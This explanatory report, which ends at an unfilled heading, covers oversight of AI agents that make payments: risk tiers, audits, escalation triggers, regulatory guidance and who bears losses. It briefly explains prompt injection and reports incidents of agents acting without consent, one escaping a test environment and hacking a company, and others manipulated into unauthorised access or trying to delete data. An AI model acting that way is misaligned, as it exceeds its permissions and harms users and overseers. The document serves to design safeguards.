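# Overseeing AI agents that make transactions: risk tiers, audits, escalation thresholds and how to choose among them

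## AI agents that spend money and the basic ways to oversee them

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the request, picks the next step and calls other software to carry it out. If that software gives access to a card, a bank account or a digital wallet, the agent can spend money. Agents now book flights and hotels, order coffee and buy data from other programs, and some firms have begun to let them pay suppliers. The payments industry calls shopping by agents "agentic commerce". *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, defines the term as AI systems finding products, negotiating purchases and executing payments for a user.

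An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Overseeing the agent means keeping its spending to what the principal wants, through rules set beforehand, approval at the time or checks afterwards. The number of payments can make this hard. A person needs several minutes to review one purchase properly, and an agent that buys data by the request can make thousands of payments in that time. So someone has to decide which payments to review, and when.

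### From instruction to settlement

Suppose an office manager asks a company's purchasing agent for twelve headsets. The agent starts from its mandate, the recorded statement of what the principal allows it to buy or pay, and within what limits. It searches, compares sellers, may negotiate with a seller's own agent, and fills a basket. Up to this point, a mistake wastes only time. The agent then places the order and sends a payment instruction. During authorisation, the bank or card network checks the account and credentials, looks for signs of fraud, and accepts or declines the payment. At settlement, the money moves to the seller's bank. The headsets arrive, and the company files the order, invoice and payment record together. When a supplier bills by invoice, the goods often arrive first and the agent pays at the end.

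Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a wrong trading signal need not move any assets at once, whereas a payment instruction changes rights and obligations. A check can come before or after the payment instruction, and its timing determines what it can achieve.

| Step | Check available there | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Comparison of the request with the mandate | The agent does not start |
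| Choice of seller | List of permitted sellers; comparison with past prices | The agent has to choose again |
| Order, before payment | Approval by a person or a second program | No money leaves |
| Authorisation | Fixed limits on the card or account; the bank's fraud screening | The bank declines the payment |
| After settlement | Comparison of payment, invoice and goods | The principal tries to get the money back |

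How well the last of these works depends on the reversal window, the time when the principal can still cancel a payment, dispute it or get a refund. This window can be long, but some payments have none.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, follows this sequence. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the steps. The agent prepares a purchase, and the user sees the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, only after the user confirms. Banks and networks still run their own evaluation, the merchant fulfils the order, and each approval leaves a record of what the user authorised. Stripe, a payments company, does something similar with its Link wallet,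 issuing a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase at shops that do not take Link, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026).

Both products put the check outside the agent, which matters because an instruction such as "always ask me first" works only if the agent follows it. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions users whose agents acted without their consent; one booked a hotel, and another sent a home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. A card that covers only one approved purchase still limits spending when the agent ignores its instructions.

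The International Monetary Fund (IMF) takes the same idea further in its note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026), which describes a tension between AI systems, whose output is probabilistic, and authorisation rules, which must give a definite yes or no. According to the trade outlet Payment Expert (2026), the IMF proposes that agents interpret what the user wants and coordinate the transaction, while authorisation and settlement stay strictly rule-bound. This is because, as Munday explains, payment systems are meant to give the same result for the same input, and reconciliation, fraud control and legal certainty depend on this.

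Fixed rules can check an amount, a date or a payee, but they cannot easily check whether a purchase was sensible. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment is within budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. A useful definition of a wrong payment has to include this kind of failure as well as familiar ones such as duplicate invoices, misplaced decimal points and fraudulent suppliers.

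### How widely agents transact

Agents still account for a tiny share of all commerce. They bought about $20 million of goods in the busiest shopping week of 2026, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) reports that this figure covers orders through Stripe's Link, and that Stripe as a whole processed $40 billion in the same period a year earlier. The agents' purchases equal about 0.05% of that total. The consultancy Bain, cited in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), puts agents at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that about 500 of roughly 320 million Uber trips and orders in the last week of October came through agents.

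Spending by AI agents is growing fast from almost nothing. Daily agent spending through Link rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, according to the same report. Larger growth figures for "AI orders" need care because they often include people whom a chatbot sent to a shop but who made the purchase themselves.

It is unclear whether agents make larger or smaller purchases than usual. Bain's two percentages imply that an agent's average purchase is worth about half the usual amount. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, found the opposite on its own network over the Thanksgiving weekend, when the average order was $221 for agents and $98 for people ordering directly. The two firms measured different populations. A designer should probably look at the payments of the agent in question instead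 of relying on either firm's figures.

Counting payments instead of dollars gives a rather different picture. Ant Group (2026) announced that its Chinese payment service, Alipay, processed more than 120 million transactions through its AI Pay product in a single week of February 2026. Customers can use it to buy a coffee or a cinema ticket by voice command, so many of these transactions probably involve little delegated judgement. Payments between programs are different. Agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Allium reported by COINTURK. These were worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each, so even a one-dollar review would cost nearly twenty times the average payment.

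Companies have been quicker to adopt agents than to give them authority. In a November 2026 study of large US companies by the research firm PYMNTS, 89% used agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Smaller firms are cautious too. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* reports a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, in which 31% wanted AI from their bank to track expenses and bills and 21% wanted it to pay them. Payment networks are preparing for agents with more authority. Mastercard has announced agents that procure services for a business, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch.

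### The four basic designs

Oversight can prevent a bad payment, detect one that has already gone through, or correct the damage by recovering the money or fixing the cause of the error. Four basic designs combine these functions in different proportions.

Under automatic execution, a payment that satisfies the fixed rules in the mandate goes through without human review. This adds no delay and almost no cost per payment. It prevents only errors that someone foresaw and wrote a rule against. It does not detect the errors that get past those rules, so a company that relies on it alone will learn of them from supplier complaints or the year-end accounts, if at all.

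Approval before payment holds a transaction until a person or a second AI system approves it. No other design applies judgement to every payment in its scope while the payment can still be refused at no cost. Its effectiveness depends on the catch rate, which is the share of bad transactions that reviewers stop among those they see. At a catch rate of 80%, one in five bad payments still goes out with a reviewer's approval. Reviewers also get tired, and they cannot spot problems that the approval screen leaves out. For example, a reviewer who sees only a hotel's name and the total cannot tell how far the hotel is from the beach. Approval also provides no information about payments that skip it.

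Consumer wallets mostly start by requiring approval for every transaction. Wagman thinks this cannot last, because an agent that needs a yes for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button", and expects users to approve the instruction instead of each transaction. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa's Jack Forestell describes how that might happen. After a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent asks whether it should stop checking. Those approvals are decent evidence that it should if the user read them, but very little if the user tapped "yes" without looking. Businesses more often set an approval limit and require approval only for transactions above that amount.

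In an audit, a reviewer selects a sample of completed payments by a stated rule, such as 200 at random each month, and compares each with the order, the invoice and the mandate. An audit cannot stop the payments it examines, and it misses nearly all individual errors. If 100 of 10,000 payments are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them. But an audit can estimate how often the agent makes errors when no one checks its payments beforehand, which neither automatic execution nor approval can do. A reviewer who finds a double payment within the reversal window can also reclaim the money, and one who finds the cause can prevent repeats.

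Escalation begins with a trigger, a condition set in advance that holds a transaction or alerts a person. A trigger could be a new payee or a price well above the last one. The system then passes the held transaction or suspected fault to someone with authority to decide. Wagman gives a consumer's version: "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". An approval limit catches every payment above a certain size, even routine ones, while a trigger can pick out a small payment that looks odd. A trigger can also respond to a running total, as with a spending cap, which limits the agent's total spending over a period. A hundred payments of $90 would all pass under an approval limit of $1,000, but together they come to $9,000 and would break any cap below that. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Escalation misses errors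 that look normal, such as a plausible invoice from a familiar supplier for goods that never arrived.

These gaps explain why working systems combine the designs. Automatic execution handles most small payments cheaply, but it is safe only if audits keep confirming that problems among them are as rare as assumed. People approve payments where a single mistake would do serious harm, and triggers flag unusual payments below the approval limit. A fault found in an audit can also become the basis for a new trigger. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, takes a similar view. It describes options ranging from human approval of every action to audit after the fact, and calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

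### A company with 10,000 payments a month

Deciding how much of each design to use takes arithmetic as well as judgement. In an example with invented figures, a company's purchasing agent makes 10,000 payments a month, worth $2,255,000 in total. Payments of every size have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the company loses half the amount of each wrong payment. With no oversight, the expected monthly loss is $2,255,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = $11,275.

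| Size of payment | Payments a month | Average amount | Total | Wrong payments expected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 8,000 | $40 | $320,000 | 80 | $1,600 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 1,700 | $350 | $595,000 | 17 | $2,975 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 280 | $3,000 | $840,000 | 2.8 | $4,200 |
| Above $10,000 | 20 | $25,000 | $500,000 | 0.2 | $2,500 |
| All | 10,000 | $225.50 | $2,255,000 | 100 | $11,275 |

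A review takes 12 minutes and costs $10, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Reviewing every payment before it goes out would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about a dozen full-time staff, and cost $100,000. It would prevent $9,020 of losses, so the company would spend about $11 for every $1 it saved.

Most of the wrong payments are small, but most of the loss comes from large ones. Eighty of the hundred wrong payments are under $100, and they account for only 14% of the loss. The 300 payments above $1,000 are 3% of all payments but account for 59% of the loss. For payments above $10,000, the average is also a poor guide to any particular month. An expected 0.2 wrong payments a month means one roughly every five months, at about $12,500 each, so a quarter without errors is little evidence that the large payments are safe.

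Two of the assumptions favor the agent. The first is the 1% error rate, which may be reasonable for routine bills but looks optimistic for open-ended shopping. iProUP reports that when Visa had 22 agents shop repeatedly for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs, though suitability is a stricter test than an accounts department applies to an invoice. The second assumption is that errors are independent of one another and of the amount. A software fault can repeat the same mistake on every order from one supplier, and a fraudster who has learned the company's approval limit will send invoices just below it.

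## What law and payment rules require, and who bears the loss

The expected loss of $11,275 a month also assumes that the company recovers half of each wrong payment. How much it can recover depends largely on payment law and on its contracts with banks, card issuers and suppliers. Financial regulators have also begun to advise firms on overseeing agents, and EU law will require human oversight of some AI systems from December 2027. A designer needs to know these rules before setting any limits, since an internal approval process cannot change them.

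### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026. The document is for banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial institutions, and it deals directly with agents that move money.

For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, which it does not specify. Dual authorisation normally means that two people must each approve the payment. The draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment, and keeping an audit trail of each agent's actions.

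In the purchasing example, restricted access could mean that the agent prepares a list of payments and an employee releases them at the bank. An attacker who gained control of the agent would then be unable to empty the account directly. However, an employee who releases hundreds of payments at once is unlikely to read every invoice, so a false one would probably still be paid.

The Financial Stability Board draft is stricter about the quality of human oversight than the quantity. Reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms should assign staff who did not build a system to monitor it, and should investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. Software can do most of the monitoring, but the firm and its staff remain accountable.

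The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the text now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A change in a supplier's bank details could be such a trigger, whatever the size of the payment.

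The FSB also dropped a line from the draft that advised firms to adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It now warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. This is a good reason to drop the comparison. A clerk's clean five-year record is some evidence of how the clerk will act next month, but an agent's record may be a poor guide to its behavior once someone has given it access to a new payment system.

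Recent incidents had also raised concern about agents that get around safeguards. CNA mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study in which a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

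None of this guidance is binding. DIGIT reports that the FSB calls its 12 practices voluntary and expects firms to adapt them to their size and risks. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit. The practices do not address an ordinary company that buys headsets, though its bank may follow them when deciding what a customer's agent can do.

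The financial industry wanted the guidance to stay that loose. GFMA (2026), representing three large trade associations in Europe, Asia and North America, argued in its response to the draft that supervisors could start treating examples as expectations, and that rigid rules about a particular technology would soon be obsolete. It objected to any wording that might require human oversight in every case, because automated controls and alerts can work better for low-risk uses than manual steps that add nothing. It also opposed the "synthetic employees" framing. It argued that oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice rather than whether a review step exists on paper.

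The purchasing example supports part of this argument, since requiring a person to approve every payment would cost the company about $11 for each $1 saved. But GFMA also wants firms to decide which uses are material, meaning important enough to need stronger controls. Its members would pay for those controls, and a supervisor cannot easily show that a firm has set its threshold too high if the principle contains no number. A firm can reduce this problem by writing down its threshold and the calculation behind it.

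### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main rule on human oversight, Article 14, will not apply to most purchasing agents because it covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

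Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk mainly if its intended use appears in Annex III, so handling money does not by itself make it high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists areas the annex covers, including recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education and critical infrastructure. Even within these areas, the Act covers only specified uses, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes.

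An agent that orders office supplies and pays the invoices therefore falls outside Article 14, however large the invoices are. That changes if the company also lets it screen applications from individual freelancers and pick whom to hire, because Annex III covers the selection of people for work, including self-employed work. A shop's agent that assesses whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments would probably fall under the creditworthiness heading. That heading excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a program that only screens payments for fraud is not high-risk under it.

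The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of technical standards. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

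Two other duties already apply to ordinary agents, though neither requires anyone to approve a payment. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which matters for an agent that negotiates by email with a supplier's sales staff. According to Mondaq, organisations using AI must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, is voluntary. It suggests checkpoints at which a person should approve an agent's action, but a company can legally choose others. Whichever checkpoints it uses, the company remains legally responsible for what its agents do.

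### When a payment counts as authorised

Guidance on oversight does not settle who pays when the oversight fails. Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the FSB's draft treats human oversight as an internal matter for each institution and does not address a customer's payment rights when an agent acts without authority.

Payment law allocates such losses, but legislators wrote most of it with thieves, relatives and employees in mind. Liability generally depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, and little on whether the purchase was sensible. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, the family allowed the agent to book and every merchant delivered, so the bank would owe them nothing for flights on the wrong weekend.

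The family would normally also owe the merchants. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed what it did. Courts elsewhere have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

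The main rules on losses differ by type of payment:

| Payment | A stranger pays without permission | An agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer debit card or bank transfer | The consumer loses up to $50 or $500, depending on how soon the bank hears of it, and possibly more after 60 days | The consumer usually bears the loss until the bank receives notice |
| US credit card | The cardholder loses at most $50 | The cardholder usually bears the loss |
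| US business bank transfer | The company often bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed security procedure | The company usually bears the loss |
| EU consumer payment | The payer loses up to €50, or everything after gross negligence | The result depends on what the payer consented to |

### US debit and credit payments

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, sets the US rules for consumer bank accounts. Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $100 on groceries, but it buys a $640 espresso machine. If a thief had stolen the card and made the same purchase, she would lose no more than $50 if she told the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. If she waited a week, she could lose up to $500.

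With the agent, she will probably lose the full $640 unless the shop takes the machine back. Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it. The official commentary applies this even when that person goes beyond the consumer's instructions, and gives relatives and co-workers as examples. The consumer is protected only against transfers made after she tells the bank, not just the agent, that she has withdrawn permission.

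The customer probably cannot rely on the argument that an agent is software, while Regulation E refers to a "person" who receives the means of access. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent made it, that company is a person to whom she gave her card details. In both cases the bank can argue that the payment was authorised.

The consumer's case is stronger if an outsider hijacked the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The consumer can argue that the attacker obtained access by fraud. The bank can reply that the attacker never held her card details and that she chose to give them to a program that strangers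 could manipulate. The regulation predates such agents and does not settle the question.

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. But use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others reason to believe that someone may act for them. A cardholder who stores a card with an agent and lets it shop for months will find it hard to argue that one bad purchase was unauthorised.

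Credit cards give consumers better protection against bad sellers. A consumer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the seller agreed to supply, normally within 60 days of the statement. This right does not cover business credit. The $50 liability cap does apply to business cards, but a company with ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to accept greater liability, so it should check its contract before giving an agent a card.

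### Business bank transfers

A company that pays suppliers by bank transfer has much less protection. In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most of these payments. A bank and its business customer usually agree on a security procedure, such as a code or digital signature, to confirm that a payment order is genuine. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even if nobody there authorised the payment.

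An exception applies if the company can prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got in through its own systems. A company would struggle to prove this after an attacker hijacked its purchasing agent, because the agent holds valid credentials and runs on systems the company controls.

The company also tends to bear the loss from ordinary mistakes. If the agent sends $50,000 instead of $5,000, the bank has carried out a valid order, and the company has to ask the supplier to return the extra $45,000. If a fraudster emails new bank details in a supplier's name and the agent accepts them, the bank may usually rely on the account number even when the name does not match.

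Article 4A lets the company shift some of the risk to its bank by placing written restrictions on its payment orders, which the bank must follow in addition to the security procedure. Suppose the company and its bank agree in writing that any transfer above $10,000 needs a second approval at the bank. If the bank executes an unauthorised $25,000 transfer without that approval, it cannot rely on the security procedure to make the company pay. The company does not have this protection if the limit appears only in the agent's mandate, because the bank never agreed to enforce it.

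### The EU position

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove authorisation, and a record that someone used the right credentials may not be enough.

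A user who confirms each purchase in a banking app has clearly consented to it. If the user instead gave the agent a password and a way to pass the security check, the bank can argue that this was either consent or gross negligence, since customers have to keep their credentials safe. The user may lose the full amount under either argument. Licensed payment initiation services are safer because the law allows them to start payments from a customer's account. If one causes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and then claims the money from the service.

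Under EU law, a payer can also seek a refund of a card payment they authorised if they had not agreed to an exact amount and the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected. They must ask within eight weeks. This could help a user whose agent agreed to an open-ended hotel bill, but not one whose agent accepted a stated but excessive price.

Business customers can have weaker rights, because they and their bank may agree to set aside several of the directive's protections, including the €50 limit and the rule that the bank must prove authorisation. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer. A business that sends payments in batches can opt out of this check, but a company whose agent pays invoices should probably keep it and make sure that a mismatch stops the payment instead of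 adding a warning that the agent can ignore.

In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on a Payment Services Regulation that would replace the directive. It would make banks refund more victims of fraudsters who pose as the bank, but a payment would still not count as unauthorised just because an agent chose poorly.

### Card network rules

Card networks add their own rules to these laws. Visa and Mastercard promise that cardholders will lose nothing from unauthorised purchases, with exceptions for some commercial cards. This often removes the $50 loss that US law leaves with the cardholder. The promise does not cover purchases that the cardholder authorised.

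For other problems, the cardholder's bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The usual grounds include fraud, a wrong amount, goods that never arrived and goods that did not match their description. If an agent orders the wrong size from an accurate listing, none of these grounds applies. The buyer then depends on the merchant's returns policy, and may have no way to recover the money for a nonrefundable flight.

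In a chargeback for online fraud, the merchant usually bears the loss, but if the cardholder's bank authenticated the buyer through a system such as 3-D Secure, the loss normally moves to that bank. Merchants therefore have a financial reason to request authentication, even when the delay annoys the agent's user.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, registers agents and gives them payment tokens tied to each agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from the same year, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that a merchant can tell it from a malicious bot. Both systems make it easier to establish which agent placed an order and with whose permission. This evidence can work against cardholders, because it may show that they approved exactly the purchase they now dispute.

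A principal can also try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid. If the purchasing company pays $500 a month for its agent and the cap is a year's fees, it could recover at most $6,000 of a $25,000 mistake, and only if it could show that the supplier was at fault.

### The share of a wrong payment that the principal loses

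All these rules affect the design only through the share of a wrong payment that the principal cannot recover. The purchasing example sets this share at 50%. Wrong payments in that example total $22,550 a month before any recovery, and the following invented mix of errors would leave half of that unrecoverable.

| Kind of wrong payment | Amount paid wrongly | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
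| Duplicates and overcharges by honest suppliers | $11,275.00 | 10% | $1,127.50 |
| Goods the company did not need | $5,637.50 | 80% | $4,510.00 |
| Transfers to fraudsters | $5,637.50 | 100% | $5,637.50 |
| All | $22,550.00 | 50% | $11,275.00 |

The company can lower this share without making the agent more accurate. If it made the payments in the fraud row by card, and chargebacks recovered half the money, the overall share would fall to 37.5% and the monthly loss to about $8,456. It would need to weigh this saving against card fees and the staff time spent on disputes.

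The share probably also varies with payment size. Companies often buy small items by card and pay large invoices by bank transfer, where recovery is harder. If the company loses 90% of each wrong payment above $10,000, its expected loss on those 20 payments is $4,500 a month, rather than the $2,500 calculated from the 50% average. Using the average would lead it to spend too little on checking them.

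The result also depends on whose losses the designer counts. A bank that has to refund unauthorised payments bears most of that loss, but it loses nothing when a customer's agent books the wrong hotel. The bank therefore has good reason to invest in detecting stolen credentials and much less reason to check whether a purchase made sense, so the principal has to arrange that check.

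## Sorting transactions into risk tiers

A company cannot practically check whether each of 10,000 payments made sense, so it has to choose which ones to review. Companies usually do this by sorting transactions into risk tiers. Transactions in the same tier get the same treatment because they could do similar harm. To set up the tiers, a company lists every action its agent can take, rates each one on several dimensions, combines the ratings into a tier, and decides how to treat each tier.

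### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions to sort into tiers should come from the agent's permissions, not its past payments, because the agent may have powers it has never used. A purchasing agent with a login to the accounting system can often add suppliers, edit their bank details and invite new users, as well as pay invoices.

Assigning one risk tier to each software tool is too coarse, because the same "pay" tool can buy a $12 cable or send a $25,000 deposit. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, takes this approach, sorting 968 tools by keyword into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk ones. This is a quick way to find dangerous tools. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents that run on small language models, instead assigns a tier to each call, meaning the tool together with the details the agent fills in. An unfiltered bulk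 deletion can then rank above a narrow deletion made with the same tool.

For the purchasing company, six dimensions cover most of what can go wrong. The table uses invented cut-offs and a scale from 1 to 3.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Above $10,000 |
| Reversibility | The company can cancel or dispute the payment | A refund depends on the payee's goodwill | No practical way to get the money back |
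| Payee | Paid before, same bank details | Listed supplier, first payment | Unknown payee or changed bank details |
| Other consequences | None | Short renewal, or access to routine data | Long contract, sensitive data or control of an account |
| Speed of repetition | A few times a day | Many times an hour | Hundreds of times before anyone could react |
| Text from strangers | Played no part | Helped the agent choose a product or seller | Told the agent where to send money |

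Reversibility depends on the payment method as well as the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades twelve classes of action largely by reversibility and treats every release of funds as irreversible. That last rule is sensible for a bank's wire transfers but too broad for a purchasing agent, since a buyer can dispute some card payments.

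The last dimension is the risk of prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should need fresh authorisation before making any change in the same session. A purchasing agent reads product pages and invoices all day, so this rule would delay nearly every purchase. The table therefore reserves the top rating for cases where untrusted text determined where the money goes.

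Software has to assign these ratings as payments arrive, and it should base them on records that the agent cannot edit. If the software relies on the agent's report that a payee is familiar, an attacker who fools the agent also corrupts the rating.

### Adding the ratings or taking the worst one

The simplest way to combine the ratings is to add them up. Six ratings give a total between 6 and 18. Suppose the company puts totals of 6 to 10 in the low tier, 11 to 14 in the middle tier and 15 to 18 in the top tier. Low-tier payments go through, and the company audits a sample afterwards. For each middle-tier payment, software compares the payment with the order and invoice, and notifies the employee who requested the payment. A person must approve every top-tier payment.

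Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay a $40 deposit to a photographer the company has never used, by an irreversible instant transfer. The payment scores 3 for reversibility, 3 for the payee and 1 for each other factor. The total is 10, so it goes through without review. A routine $25,000 bank transfer to an established supplier also avoids review, with a total of 9: 3 for amount, 2 for reversibility and 1 for each other factor.

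The company cannot fix this by moving the cut-off. A payment needs at least three ratings of 3 to reach 15 points, because two 3s and four 2s make only 14. If the company lowered the top tier to 8 points so that a single 3 qualified, any payment with two 2s would qualify too. Adding the ratings makes several mild concerns count as much as one serious concern, though they are often not equivalent.

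The alternative rule sets a payment's tier by its highest-scoring dimension. A single 3 puts the payment in the top tier, and a 2 puts it in at least the middle tier. Under this rule, both the $40 and the $25,000 transfers go to a person.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses this rule to classify whole agents. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the ratings, but any single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. One of its examples, a system that gives people advice using regulated data, averages only 1.42 but still counts as high risk because of the data. The average is meant to separate low from medium risk, but under the stated rules it never changes an agent's tier, because an agent rated 1 on every dimension always averages exactly 1, and one whose highest rating is 2 is medium risk whatever its average.

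The paper considers the objection that its rule is too strict and could discourage useful tools, and mentions speech-recording technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite high-risk features. It answers that no number of safe properties should offset a dangerous one. This is convincing for an agent that could leak medical records, because low risk ratings on its other properties wouldn't limit the harm. It is weaker for a $40 payment, because the small amount limits the harm, at least if the payment happens only once.

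*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues formally that detection and reversal cannot be enough when harm is both irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear. The firm then has to withhold the permission from the agent or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation. A single $40 transfer may be irreversible, but the loss is small enough to bear. A fault that could repeat the transfer a thousand times in a morning might meet both conditions, so speed of repetition needs its own rating.

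There are also intermediate methods. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insuring agents, first rates irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 0.90 for a committed financial transaction, and then weighs the other dimensions. This separates payments from harmless lookups, but every committed payment gets 0.90 unless the firm changes the default. Surapani and colleagues accept risk scores for deciding when an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval, but say that a score must never override a fixed prohibition. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's submission to the Financial Stability Board, similarly argues that good controls elsewhere cannot make up for unrestricted access to customers' money.

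### What the stricter rule costs

Suppose that 500 of the company's 10,000 monthly payments have at least one rating of 3, and that 60 of those reach 15 points. The worst-dimension rule then sends 440 more payments to a reviewer than the sum does. If each review takes 12 minutes and costs $10, the extra reviews take 88 hours a month, about half of one employee's time, and cost $4,400.

If none of the 20 payments above $10,000 reaches 15 points, the stricter rule adds reviews of all 20, which cost $200 and prevent $2,000 of expected loss. The other 420 extra reviews cost $4,200. Because the reviewer catches 80% of errors, these 420 reviews pay for themselves only if the expected loss averages at least $12.50 per payment. The average across all payments of up to $10,000 is about $0.88, so the payments selected for review would need an expected loss roughly 14 times that average.

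With none of the $40 deposit recoverable, the review is worth $10 only if the payment has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. However, a payee that has been paid once looks familiar the next time. If a false payee could collect $40 a week for a year, $2,080 is at stake, and a 0.6% chance of fraud is enough to justify the review. The reviewer should therefore spend those 12 minutes checking who the payee is rather than whether $40 is a fair price.

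The company could also relax the rule for payments under $100, where it costs most. A payment that scores 3 on only one of payee and reversibility would go in the middle tier, and one that scores 3 on both would stay in the top tier. A person would still review the photographer's deposit, but not a $15 card purchase from a new shop. If this moved 250 payments, it would save $2,500 a month. However, someone could avoid review by making many small card charges, so the company would need a spending cap. The company should not apply the exception to contracts, data or account access, because the resulting loss can far exceed the payment.

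### Three published schemes

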